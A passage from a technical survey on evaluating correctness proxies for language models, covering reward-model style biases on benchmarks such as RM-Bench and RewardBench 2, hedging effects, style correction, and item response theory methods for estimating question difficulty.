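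Choosing the top answer can still make a system more accurate, but a given score no longer indicates the same chance of error as it did before the choice. This matters when the system uses a score threshold to decide which answers to accept. The researchers set thresholds on individual answers that should have kept the error rate below 5%. After the system picked the best of 16 answers, the error rate exceeded 5% in 44 of 67 combinations. When they set the thresholds on chosen answers instead, it exceeded 5% in none of them.

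The same approach works for calibration. The researchers fitted a correction to the answers the system had chosen, using each chosen answer's score, the number of candidates, and the candidates' average score. Across 184 settings, which also included systems that pass uncertain questions to a slower process, such corrections reduced the largest overconfidence from 20.5 points to 2.1, but overconfidence of up to 6.1 points remained on datasets not used for fitting.

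## Fluent and detailed wrong answers

Someone who cannot check whether an answer is correct can still judge how well it is written. Judge models, reward models and human raters all respond to the writing as well as the content, so a wrong answer can score highly because it reads well. Fluency, familiar wording, detail and an assured tone usually go with correct answers, but wrong answers can have them too, for a different reason in each case.

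### Four surface signals

Grammatical fluency used to be good evidence of the quality of machine-written text, because weak systems made grammar and content errors together. Current language models are about equally fluent whether their answers are right or wrong. Differences in fluency can still mislead, and they probably helped the translation metric that scored well without seeing the source text.

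Perplexity is low when a text resembles what the model learned from. For a response of T tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_T,

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log pₜ)

A language model learns which words tend to follow which. This favours correct answers on subjects where most of the available text is correct, but it can also make a common falsehood more probable than a rarely stated truth. After "Lightning never strikes the same place", the word "twice" is almost certain, although lightning often hits the same tall building again. Some undisputed truths are also improbable because they contain a little-known name or number.

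Suppose two ten-token answers differ only in the last token, and each shared token has a probability of 0.8. If the familiar wrong ending has a probability of 0.7 and the rare correct one 0.1, the wrong answer has a perplexity of 1.27 and the correct one 1.54. In a 100-token answer with the same difference, the perplexities are 1.25 and 1.28. The word that decides whether a long answer is correct barely affects its perplexity, but small changes of wording throughout the answer can affect it a lot.

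Length goes with correctness because a complicated question needs a full answer, and someone who knows a subject has more to say about it. A language model can also produce details that it has no good basis for, and each one is another chance to be wrong. If ten details are each right 95% of the time, independently, only 60% of answers get all ten right. Raters tend to favour longer answers anyway. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, cite an earlier finding that the preferred response is the longer one in 56% to 63% of pairs in open preference datasets. (Reasoning traces are a separate case, since longer ones tend to contain more errors.)

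People usually state an answer plainly when they know it and hedge when they are unsure, partly because confident mistakes damage their credibility. A language model has no such incentive unless its training provides one. Tone is also separate from stated numerical confidence, because an answer can sound certain without giving a probability.

### Plain correct answers against polished wrong ones

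Testing whether a reward model responds to style or correctness requires pairs of responses in which style favors one and correctness favors the other. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example about Schrödinger's cat. A correct sentence saying that the cat illustrates quantum superposition got a reward of 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered the reward only to 4.47. Adding a vague clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its reward to 4.66.

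The full benchmark has 1,327 prompts in chat, code, mathematics and safety, each with a correct and an incorrect response, mostly written by GPT-4o. Unit tests and answer keys settled which code and mathematics answers were correct, and people checked the chat answers. GPT-4o then produced three versions of every response: a short one, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing each correct version with each incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt:

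- Easy: the correct response has the more elaborate style.
- Normal: both have the same style.
- Hard: the incorrect response has the more elaborate style.

The reward model with the best average, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, chose the correct response in 89.0% of Easy comparisons, 74.7% of Normal ones and 46.6% of Hard ones. Guessing would give 50%. Hard comparisons pair a plain correct answer with a more elaborate wrong one, and the model preferred the wrong one about seven times in ten in mathematics (28.4% accuracy) and code (30.7%). Of the 20 best models, 13 scored below 50% on Hard comparisons.

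A reward model can fall below chance even if correctness raises its scores. Suppose the correct response's advantage in content varies between pairs like a bell curve with mean d and standard deviation 1, and a more elaborate style adds a fixed bonus b. If Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z, then

Easy = Φ(d + b), Normal = Φ(d), Hard = Φ(d − b)

Hard accuracy drops below 50% when b is larger than d. For the Skywork model, d is about 0.67 and b about 0.66, so style counted for roughly as much as content. (This is a rough fit, because it uses averages over four very different domains.)

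A model can also score well on Hard comparisons because it favours plain answers. SOLAR-10.7B, a chat model, did so, scoring 69.4% on Hard comparisons but only 57.5% on Easy ones. The comparison between levels also depends on GPT-4o having preserved the content when it changed the style. Even in the Normal chat comparisons, the detailed wrong answers were longer than the detailed correct ones, at 406 tokens against 351 in plain text.

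### Newer reward models

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports much better results for a series of models with at most 8 billion parameters. The developers used human and machine checks to select 26 million preference pairs from a pool of 40 million. For their best model, they also added corrected versions of discarded pairs. The table lists three of the new models alongside the 2024 one, with d and b estimated as above.

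| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Content (d) | Style (b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, 2024 | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| V2, Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| V2, Qwen3-8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% | 1.07 | 0.44 |
| V2, Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% | 1.87 | 0.23 |

The best model improved mostly by getting better at judging content, though its style bonus also shrank. The strongest reward models therefore no longer typically score below chance on RM-Bench. The smallest model is still only slightly better than chance on Hard comparisons, and the best model averages 96.0% on RM-Bench but 83.4% on JudgeBench, another set of pairs in which one answer is objectively correct.

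Progress has been uneven across domains. In *RightDiff*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model to list the differences between two answers and separate those that matter, such as factual errors, from those that don't, such as formatting. Their 8-billion-parameter version scored 76.1% on RM-Bench, with 92.4% in safety but only 63.2% in code. All nine reward models in their comparison that write out an assessment before giving a verdict scored between 54.6% and 66.6% in code. They call their results state of the art, but their comparison leaves out the Skywork V2 models.

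#### RewardBench 2 by domain

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder by giving the reward model one correct response and three incorrect ones, so random guessing scores 25%. A model that picks the correct response over a single incorrect one 87% of the time would pick it over all three about 66% of the time, if the comparisons were independent. Most of the 1,865 prompts came from unpublished real conversations. The table shows the range of accuracy among the 21 leading models in the paper's main results.

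| Domain | What makes a response wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | complying with a request it should refuse | 88–97% |
| Focus | it answers a slightly different request | 81–98% |
| Factuality | false statements | 67–87% |
| Mathematics | a wrong solution | 62–90% |
| Precise instruction following | breaking one exact constraint | 35–66% |

(A sixth domain, Ties, has questions with several correct answers and a different scoring rule.)

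The models did well when wrong responses strayed from the request or complied with a request that should have been refused. They did worst when a response could look good in every way except for breaking a rule such as "Answer without the letter u". The models' ranking also varied by domain. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest accuracy in mathematics (89.8%) and the lowest in Focus (80.5%), so an evaluator who chose a reward model by its average accuracy could get a poor one for a particular domain.

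The factuality labels are weaker than the others because they come from agreement between two language models, with only spot checks by people. Style can also contribute to the scores. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built simple predictors that used only surface features such as length, punctuation and formatting. These predictors picked the preferred response 62.4% of the time on pairs from RewardBench 2, and 54.7% of the time on RM-Bench, where every style appears among both the preferred and the rejected responses.

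### Hedges and confidence statements

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including three from the Skywork V2 series. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of correct answers and compared these with unhedged wrong answers. The hedge lowered accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. In 15 of the 20 combinations of reward model and test, the hedged correct answer scored higher than the wrong one less than half the time. The Skywork V2 model based on Llama-3.1-8B, which then led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, scored the hedged correct answer higher in only 26.5% of comparisons on school arithmetic and 46.3% on MMLU.

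Some penalty for hedging is reasonable when the answer is correct, since a plain correct answer is more useful than a hesitant one. But a hedge on a wrong answer helps the reader, and the same Skywork model gave a hedged wrong answer a higher reward than a plain wrong one at most 10% of the time on each of the four tests.

The researchers also attached the labels "confidence: low", "medium" and "high" to answers. For the correct answer to each question, they recorded which label earned the highest reward and compared this with whether the reward model had ranked that answer above the wrong ones. A well-calibrated reward model should favour the "high" label mainly on questions where it ranks the correct answer first. The Spearman correlation was between 0.00 and 0.35, so the preferred label depended only weakly on whether the model had ranked the answers correctly. This calculation used only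 the labels on correct answers, so it does not show how much a claim of high confidence raises the reward for a wrong answer. The hedging test is better evidence for that.

Judge models have trouble with hedges too. Chen and colleagues (the construct-validity study) edited scientific claims so that they went beyond their evidence, for example by changing "may improve" to "improves". Three people confirmed which edits made a claim stronger. The researchers set each of seven judges' thresholds so that it changed its verdict on no more than 10% of harmless edits. At those thresholds, the judges changed their verdicts on 21.0% of removed hedges and 23.5% of added intensifiers, compared with 44.5% of edits that strengthened a quantifier, such as "some" to "most". (The abstract also presents an effect of prompting for accuracy, but the researchers had not measured it.)

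### Human raters without the means to check

Reward models often learn from human preferences, and people may have the same weaknesses. When Chen and colleagues tested their surface-only predictors on human votes from MT-Bench, a set of comparisons between chatbots, the predictors matched 67.4% of the votes, the highest figure for any public dataset they tested this way. This fits the idea that people reward polish, but the better answers may simply have been longer.

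An experiment in *Skywork-Reward-V2* comes closer to isolating the effect of being able to check answers. The same annotators labelled three comparable sets of response pairs under different conditions, and the researchers trained a reward model on each set of labels.

| What the annotators had | Reward model's average score |
|---|---|
| No new labels (starting point) | 71.0 |
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 |
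| Also guidelines and a description of what the task required | 72.1 |
| The full procedure, with search engines and strong language models | 74.2 |

*Skywork-Reward-V2* reports differences of up to 0.6 points between the three sets themselves, so the 0.4-point gain from unaided labels may not be a real improvement. Annotators who could look things up produced much more useful labels. However, the experiment measured the trained model rather than the annotators' mistakes, and it did not compare experts with non-experts or vary how confident an answer sounded. It supports the view that unaided raters miss a lot, but not the specific claim that an answer's tone misleads them.

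People can notice tone when the task directs them to it. In the study of scientific claims, most of the annotators agreed that removing a hedge had made the claim stronger in 48 of 58 cases. They were asked a narrow question, whether a sentence went beyond its evidence, which is different from choosing the better of two long answers.

### What style adjustment removes

When style biases are well understood, an evaluator could measure each surface feature and correct for it. Chatbot Arena's style control, for example, accounts for length and Markdown when comparing models. This can remove an unfair advantage from a model that writes long, heavily formatted answers, but it can't make up for raters not having judged the content.

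Let X stand for a response's surface features and f(X) for the part of its score that the evaluator attributes to them. The adjusted score is

S′ = S − f(X)

If a correct response c and a wrong response w have the same features, f(X) cancels, and

S′(c) − S′(w) = S(c) − S(w)

So the adjustment cannot change which of the two gets the higher score, however accurately the evaluator estimates f. In the Schrödinger's cat example, it could remove the extra reward for the longer wrong answer, but the other two answers would still score 4.48 and 4.47.

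Retraining could also improve the judgement of content, but the evidence so far shows little improvement. Wang and colleagues retrained a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B with more weight on training pairs that should reduce its style bias.

| RM-Bench comparisons | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| Normal | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% |
| Overall | 66.9% | 66.4% |

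In the bell-curve model, the style bonus fell from 0.67 to 0.23, while the content advantage barely changed, from 0.54 to 0.50. The method gained about as much accuracy on Hard comparisons as it lost on Easy ones. Wang and colleagues also used RM-Bench results to choose the weights, so the Hard gain partly reflects tuning to the benchmark. A second version of their method raised Normal accuracy by only 0.6 points.

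Fein and colleagues found the same thing when reward models chose among 64 answers to an arithmetic question. They removed a direction that tracked length from each model's internal representation. The average correlation between reward and length within a question fell from 0.076 to 0.007 in absolute value, but the accuracy of the chosen answers rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

Wrong answers that closely resemble correct ones can be the hardest to catch. On formal mathematical proofs, *FormalRewardBench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 identified the correct proof in 60% of pairs with a verbose wrong proof, but in only 46% of pairs where the wrong proof differed minimally. GPT-5.2 scored 36% and 26%. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the opposite weakness, with 10% and 46%, so correcting for length might help it and would probably do little for the other two. (Several models scored 0%, which suggests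 that the benchmark counts ties as errors, so 50% may not be the chance level.)

#### Corrections that go too far

Controlling a feature can also reverse its bias. The original RewardBench was designed to keep preferred responses from being longer than rejected ones, but Chen and colleagues found that always choosing the shorter response is right 59.7% of the time in the released data. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) notes another cue in the mathematics questions, where the preferred answer often puts its result in a box while the rejected one puts it under a heading. Newer tests also have a length bias. In *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a rule based on length alone did worse than chance on every benchmark, so the correct answers were more often the shorter ones.

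Reward models can learn the reversed bias. Fein and colleagues compared a wrong solution to an arithmetic problem with a correct solution of similar length, then with a version of that correct solution more than twice as long.

| Reward model | Accuracy, short correct solution | Accuracy, long correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
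| Skywork V2, Llama-3.1-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| AllenAI, Llama-3.1-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |

The oldest model rewarded length, and the newer ones penalized it enough to choose wrong answers more often. Some of this drop in accuracy may come from errors introduced by the small model that did the rewriting.

Even an accurate correction can remove useful information. If an answer is longer because it covers a necessary exception, its length is a consequence of quality, like blood pressure in the earlier drug example, and adjusting for length hides part of the difference the evaluator wants to measure. Tone also carries content, since "may improve" and "improves" are different claims and only one may be true. When Fein and colleagues removed the directions that tracked confidence labels, the correlation between the preferred label and the reward model's own success rose from 0.18 to 0.39 for one Skywork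 model but fell from 0.35 to 0.13 for another. The correction had removed useful information in the second model's preference for confident answers along with the bias.

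## Defining and estimating difficulty

The studies described so far define difficulty differently. Vaugrante and Hagendorff selected the questions on which their judges disagreed, Feng and colleagues used levels that people had assigned to competition problems, and LifeEval calculated difficulty from life tables. Two definitions can place the same question at different difficulty levels, so a proxy could work on hard questions under one definition but not another.

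| Definition | What it measures | For whom |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people who fail | how often people get the question wrong | the people who took the test |
| Share of models that fail | how often models get it wrong | the models tested |
| Expert rating or school level | a judgement of who should be able to answer it | usually students |
| Human solving time | how much work a correct answer takes | people with the skills to solve it |
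| Features of the text | length, vocabulary or number of steps | no particular group |

Failure rates are based on actual attempts at a question, but they require an answer key and many test-takers. Expert ratings require fewer resources but are less objective. Cabrera, Saxton-Knight and D'Arcy point out in *Too long; didn't solve* (2026) that a label such as "undergraduate" is largely subjective and depends partly on a country's education system.

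Solving time measures effort more than the chance of failure. A long sum takes a while, but few people get it wrong, whereas a riddle may take seconds for those who see the trick while everyone else fails to solve it. Text features are the easiest measures to compute but the least direct. For example, Fermat's last theorem can be stated in one sentence but is very hard to prove.

### The Rasch model

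If 80% of models fail a question, the question may be hard or the models may be weak. Item response theory, a set of methods from educational testing, estimates both at once. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each test-taker an ability and each question a difficulty. The chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between them:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

A model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly when its ability equals the question's difficulty. A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance on a question with a difficulty of 0 and a 27% chance on one with a difficulty of 2. For multiple-choice questions, researchers often add a guessing term g, which changes the chance from P to g + (1 − g)P. With four options and g at 25%, the 27% chance rises to 45%.

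Under the formula, a question's raw failure rate depends on which models try it. Models with an ability of 1 fail the question of difficulty 2 on 73% of attempts, but models with an ability of 3 fail it on only 27%. Ranking questions by failure rate can therefore put them in the wrong order if different models answered them. Suppose the weaker models tried that question and the stronger ones tried another with a difficulty of 3. The failure rates would be 73% and 50%, so the easier question would look harder. The Rasch model can correct this as long as shared questions, or models that tried both questions, link the two groups.

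Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, fitted Rasch models to 25 benchmarks. They prefer this to raw failure rates because they think difficulty should depend on how capable the failing models are, as well as on how many fail. But when every model has answered every question equally often, the best-fitting difficulty in the basic Rasch model depends only on the number of failures, so it ranks the questions exactly as the failure rate does. In that case, the benefit of the Rasch model is a scale on which new models and questions can also be placed.

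### Discrimination

The Rasch model assumes that ability helps equally on every question. The two-parameter model drops this assumption by adding a discrimination parameter, a, which sets how steeply the chance of success rises with ability:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

When two questions have different values of a, which one is harder can depend on the respondent's ability. Question A below has a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 2, and question B has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 0.5.

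| Ability | Chance on question A | Chance on question B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 62% |
| 2 | 88% | 73% |
| 3 | 98% | 82% |

Question A is harder for the two weaker models and easier for the two stronger ones, so no single ranking of the questions by difficulty is right for all four.

Discrimination also helps to find faulty questions. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) fitted the two-parameter model to results from 102 language models and found that many questions with low discrimination had wrong labels. Ability doesn't help on a question with a wrong label, and such a question can end up in the hardest stratum, where it would make a good proxy look bad.

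### How well the definitions agree

*When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* compared difficulty for models with difficulty for people on two sets of 500 competition mathematics problems, HARP and E2H-AMC. The researchers tested eight open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters and defined a problem's difficulty as the share of these models that failed it. This measure's Spearman correlation with the human-based labels was 0.354 on HARP (95% interval 0.282 to 0.430) and 0.535 on E2H-AMC (0.467 to 0.598).

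Part of the difference between the two sets comes from noise in the model-based measure. When the researchers split the eight models into two groups of four in all 35 possible ways, the median correlation between the groups' difficulty rankings was 0.463 on HARP and 0.818 on E2H-AMC. If two halves correlate at r, the Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of the whole as 2r / (1 + r), which gives 0.63 and 0.90. Dividing each human–model correlation by the square root of the model-based measure's reliability raises the correlations to about 0.44 and 0.56. These figures are rough because the formula treats every disagreement between the groups as noise, but they suggest that models and people would still disagree a good deal about difficulty even with many more models.

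Sun and colleagues report much more stable rankings. When they removed one of their 12 models and refitted the rest, the new difficulty estimates had an average Spearman correlation of at least 0.97 with the originals on every benchmark they tested this way. However, both sets of estimates include the same 11 models, so they could hardly differ much. Comparing estimates from separate groups of models would better test whether the ranking holds for models outside the study.

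Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated question difficulty by fitting a Rasch model to each of six datasets, using results from a public leaderboard for 4,354 to 5,870 models per dataset. They then compared these estimates with several human-based measures of difficulty. On ARC, a set of school science questions, difficulty for models correlated positively but weakly with school grade, expert ratings and the type of thinking required. On MMLU-Pro, most human-based measures had no correlation with difficulty for models, or a negative one.

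Text features were even less consistent. Cabrera and colleagues compared length with the failure rates of five models over five attempts each on 607 new mathematics problems.

| Source | Text feature | Question set | Correlation with difficulty for models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kordi and colleagues | answer length | MATH | 0.56 |
| Kordi and colleagues | answer length | MMLU-Pro | −0.28 |
| Kordi and colleagues | reasoning steps | GSM8K | 0.49 |
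| Kordi and colleagues | reasoning steps | MATH | −0.08 |
| Cabrera and colleagues | solution length | 607 new problems | 0.32 |
| Cabrera and colleagues | length of the problem | 607 new problems | 0.28 |

In Cabrera and colleagues' fitted model, a problem twice as long has a failure rate about 8 points higher. Their dataset excluded any problem that Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 could solve, which probably removed many easy problems and may have weakened the correlations. Solution length also depends on how fully the author wrote out the steps.

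Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) present a more favourable comparison in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*. They estimated the difficulty of the 500 problems in MATH-500 from the answers of 140 models. The median estimate rose with the human-assigned level (1 to 5), except in cases such as level 1 in geometry and level 3 in intermediate algebra. The estimates also varied more at the higher levels.

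Rising medians are compatible with the weak correlations found elsewhere. If two measures correlate at 0.35, questions in the top third on one average only about 0.4 standard deviations above the mean on the other. The medians would still rise steadily from group to group, but many questions in the top group would be easier than a typical question in the bottom group. Human difficulty levels may therefore be good enough to show that a proxy gets worse as mathematics gets harder, but they are a poor way to identify the particular problems that are hard for models.

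### Why confidence should not define difficulty

An evaluator testing whether a model's confidence tracks response quality on hard questions needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on that confidence. This rules out using the model's own uncertainty to measure difficulty, even though it requires neither an answer key nor other test-takers.

In the earlier example of a masked failure, 48 high-confidence answers to the 100 hard questions were incorrect. If the evaluator called every low-confidence question hard, all 48 errors would move to the easy group, where 89% of the answers are correct. Each group would then contain only one level of confidence, so the AUROC would be 0.5 in both and the evaluator would not see the reversal on hard questions.

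The same problem affects related signals. An evaluator validating agreement between samples should not define difficulty by how often the model changes its answer, and one validating length should not define difficulty by length.

*When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* avoids the circularity with a leave-one-model-out method. To test a signal from one of the eight models, the researchers defined difficulty as the failure rate of the other seven. If they had included the tested model, each of its failures would have raised the problem's difficulty by 12.5 percentage points and biased the results.

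They compared four main signals:

- Answer instability is the share of answer pairs that disagree when the model answers seven rewordings of a problem.
- Answer entropy measures how widely seven answers to the original wording are spread. It is zero if all seven mean the same thing.
- Solution length is the number of tokens the model writes.
- Token entropy measures how uncertain the model is about each next token, averaged over the response.

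| Signal | HARP | E2H-AMC | HARP, correct answers only | E2H-AMC, correct answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer instability | 0.532 | 0.557 | 0.423 | 0.550 |
| Answer entropy | 0.509 | 0.508 | 0.398 | 0.476 |
| Solution length | 0.573 | 0.489 | 0.481 | 0.588 |
| Token entropy | 0.236 | 0.262 | 0.150 | 0.133 |

The last two columns include only problems that the model under test answered correctly, so the signals must reflect more than that model's errors. On one HARP problem that six of the eight models failed, Qwen3-8B answered the original wording correctly. Across the seven rewordings, it gave the correct answer twice, the same wrong answer three times and no usable answer twice, which suggests that its first success was partly luck. Among problems that the model got wrong, the correlations were much weaker, between 0.14 and 0.21 across both sets.

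The small differences between the top three signals do not show which is best, because the researchers measured instability and answer entropy on only four models per set and the other two signals on eight. Even a correlation of 0.573 accounts for only about a third of the variation in the difficulty ranking. That might help decide how much computing time to spend on a problem, but it is weak evidence for assigning a question to a difficulty stratum.

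### Estimating difficulty from the text

A new question has no failure rate yet, and running trials with students is slow and expensive. Several researchers have therefore asked language models to judge a question's difficulty from its text.

In *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026) tested ten models on 1,031 questions from Brazil's national school-leaving exam. They compared the models' difficulty ratings, from 1 to 10, with official difficulties calculated from students' answers. With the best of up to eight prompts for each model, the rank correlations ranged from 0.10 for Llama 3 to 0.37 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

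A correlation of 0.37 is too low for sorting questions into reliable bands. If predicted and actual difficulties both followed bell curves, about half of the questions in the predicted hardest third would belong there, compared with a third by chance, and about 18% would belong in the easiest third. The researchers translated the questions into English and replaced diagrams with imperfect descriptions, which may have made the models perform somewhat worse.

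Every model also underestimated how hard the questions were for students, by about 1 point in most cases and about 3 points for OpenAI's o3. A rule that gave every question the average difficulty had a typical error of 1.19 points, smaller than any model's (the best was 1.40), even though such a rule can't rank questions. Evaluators should therefore check rank correlation as well as average error.

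Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, used 1,443 reading and writing questions from a US-style college admission exam, each labelled easy, medium or hard. They measured agreement between predicted and labelled difficulty using a weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and penalizes large errors more than small ones. GPT-4.1 scored 0.578. ConvBERT, a much smaller model trained on labelled questions from the same exam, scored 0.625, but the test set had only 217 questions, so the difference is weak evidence that ConvBERT is better.

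All the language models had trouble rating the hard questions, and GPT-5.4 tended to rate questions as easier than they were. Mistakes on hard questions are the most harmful kind in a study of proxies, because some of those questions would be placed in easier strata. Wang and colleagues think that more capable models rate most questions as easy because they can answer them easily.

Models may be somewhat better at predicting what other models find hard. On the two competition sets, models rated how difficult each problem would be for a strong AI system on a scale from 1 to 5, and their ratings had average correlations of 0.466 and 0.390 with the failure rates of the other models. The comparison is loose because these questions differ from the Brazilian ones.

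Another approach uses language models in place of students. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier study that fitted a Rasch model to answers from 65 language models. Its difficulty estimates had a correlation of 0.35 with those from a standard calibration. Brant and colleagues cite another study in which a diverse group of language models came much closer to human difficulties, so the choice of models probably matters a lot.

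When a new question has an answer key, an evaluator who cares about difficulty for models has little reason to estimate it from the question's text. Sun and colleagues keep the abilities of their 12 reference models fixed, have each model attempt the new question several times, and find the difficulty that best explains the results. For example, if a model with an ability of 1 succeeds on 27% of its attempts, the question's difficulty is about 2. Text-based estimates are more useful for choosing which questions to test first.

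### Choices for a validation set

#### Whose difficulty

An evaluator who wants to know where a proxy fails for a current model should measure difficulty with models of similar strength that are not under evaluation. If the evaluator instead used the leave-one-out method with several models, the same question could fall in different difficulty strata for different models.

Difficulty estimates from weaker models remain partly useful for stronger ones. Kordi and colleagues tested newer Qwen3 models that had played no part in their estimates, and accuracy still fell steadily from the easiest questions to the hardest. But the point at which questions become hard depends on the model. On E2H-AMC, Gemma-3-12B and Phi-4 solved none of the 33 problems in the hardest band, while GPT-5.4 solved a third of them. In the next-hardest band, the two smaller models averaged 23% and GPT-5.4 scored 69%.

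Difficulty for people matters when people have to catch the proxy's mistakes. A reviewer who can't answer a question may accept a confident wrong answer that the proxy also scored highly. Since the two kinds of difficulty agree only moderately, an evaluator who cares about both should record them separately.

#### Bands or a continuous scale

Kordi and colleagues divided each dataset into ten bands with equal numbers of questions. That works with thousands of models, but a study of one model may have too few errors in some bands to estimate the AUROC precisely. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the model gets 3% of the easy ones wrong. In a band of 100 easy questions it makes three errors, and the standard error of the AUROC is about 0.17. If the easiest third of the test forms one band, it contains ten errors and the standard error falls to about 0.09.

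Difficulty still varies within wide bands, so even a score that only reflects difficulty can have a high AUROC there, as in the earlier example where a mix of easy and hard questions gave 0.80.

A continuous scale avoids this trade-off. The evaluator can fit a logistic regression with the proxy score S, the difficulty D and their product:

log-odds of a correct answer = c + b₁S − b₂D + b₃(S × D)

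The effect of the proxy at difficulty D is b₁ + b₃D. If b₁ is 1 and b₃ is −0.5, higher scores predict correct answers below a difficulty of 2, carry no information at 2 and predict wrong answers above it. This model uses every question, but it assumes that the effect changes linearly with difficulty. A sudden failure on the hardest few questions could go unnoticed, so plotting a few difficulty bands is also worthwhile.

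#### Where to cut

Bands with equal numbers of questions use the data efficiently, but what counts as "hard" then depends on the test. The hardest fifth of an easy test may be easier than the middle of a difficult one.

Dividing the difficulty scale into bands of equal width can leave some bands nearly empty. In AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, Sun and colleagues found a gap covering 22% of the range from the easiest problem to the hardest. HumanEval has 164 programming problems and still has a gap of 17%, so small size is not the only cause.

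A third option is to set the cuts where the evaluated model's expected success rate is 75% and 25%. Under the Rasch model without guessing, these cuts are 1.1 below and 1.1 above the evaluated model's ability, so for a model with an ability of 1 they are at −0.1 and 2.1. The middle band contains questions the model could plausibly get right or wrong, and the bands have the same meaning in every domain. The evaluator should estimate the model's ability from separate questions and fix the cuts before examining the proxy's performance.

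#### Whether one dimension is enough

A single difficulty scale assumes that all the questions draw on the same ability. Sun and colleagues compared the Rasch model with more complicated statistical models, using a criterion that penalizes extra parameters. The criterion favoured the Rasch model over the two-parameter model on 21 of the 25 benchmarks, and the two-parameter fits had computational problems on the other four. Statistical models with two or three kinds of ability mostly gave unstable estimates. But most of these benchmarks had results from only 12 test-taking models, which is very little data for estimating extra parameters for every question. The tests are therefore stronger evidence for using a simple statistical model with so few test-takers than for difficulty having only one dimension.

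Hofmann and colleagues reached a similar practical conclusion using 102 models. A separate one-dimensional scale for each of six benchmarks worked better than either a single scale for all six or multidimensional models. This favours estimating difficulty separately for each domain in a validation set that covers several, with enough shared reference models to compare the domains.

Even a good difficulty scale for each domain can give the same rating to a misleading question and one that is merely hard. Evaluators should therefore also record, for each question, the share of models that gave the most common wrong answer among those that answered incorrectly.

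## Measurement errors that resemble a failing proxy

A working proxy can have an AUROC near 0.5 on hard questions if the evaluator chose the stratum badly or marked the answers incorrectly. Four errors are worth ruling out before concluding that the proxy has failed: strata defined by the answers under test, a narrow range of difficulty, lucky guesses and wrong answer keys.

### Strata defined by the answers under test

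Su and colleagues called a question easy for a model if all ten of its sampled answers were right, hard if all ten were wrong, and medium otherwise. This worked for comparing response lengths between groups, but it would not work for validating a proxy within each group. Every answer in the hard group is wrong, so the proxy's AUROC and its correlation with correctness are both undefined there.

A looser rule gives a number, but it can be misleading. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions twice. Its chance of answering correctly is 80% on half of them and 40% on the other half, and it reports those probabilities as its confidence. It gets one answer right and one wrong on 400 questions, which the evaluator puts in a middle stratum.

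| Answers used for the test | Right, 80% confidence | Wrong, 80% confidence | Right, 40% confidence | Wrong, 40% confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same two attempts | 160 | 160 | 240 | 240 | 0.50 |
| One new attempt | 128 | 32 | 96 | 144 | 0.69 |

Confidence looks worthless on the original attempts because each question contributes one right and one wrong answer with the same score. Any score that is the same for every response to a question would look worthless here, however well it tracked difficulty. On a new attempt, confidence has an AUROC of 0.69, close to the 0.71 for the whole test.

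Measured calibration suffers too. If the evaluator instead calls a question hard when the model's first attempt fails, this perfectly calibrated model looks overconfident by 50 percentage points on those first attempts, but not at all on new attempts at the same questions. This is regression to the mean, because some of the first failures were bad luck.

The remedy is to sort questions with one set of samples and test the proxy on another. Sorting with more samples reduces regression to the mean but does not eliminate it. A model that fails a question ten times out of ten could still have a success rate as high as 26% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval).

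Sorting questions by other models' results, as in the leave-one-model-out method, also works. Su and colleagues similarly compared questions that both of their models always solved with questions that only one always solved. On MATH, one model averaged 1,691 tokens on the first set and 2,833 on the questions that only it always solved. It was always right on both sets, so its own failures cannot explain the difference. An AUROC, however, requires choosing questions by the other model's results alone, because requiring the tested model to succeed every time would again leave no wrong answers to compare with the right ones.

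### A narrow range

Correlations shrink when nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong, so the AUROC is the better measure for comparing strata.

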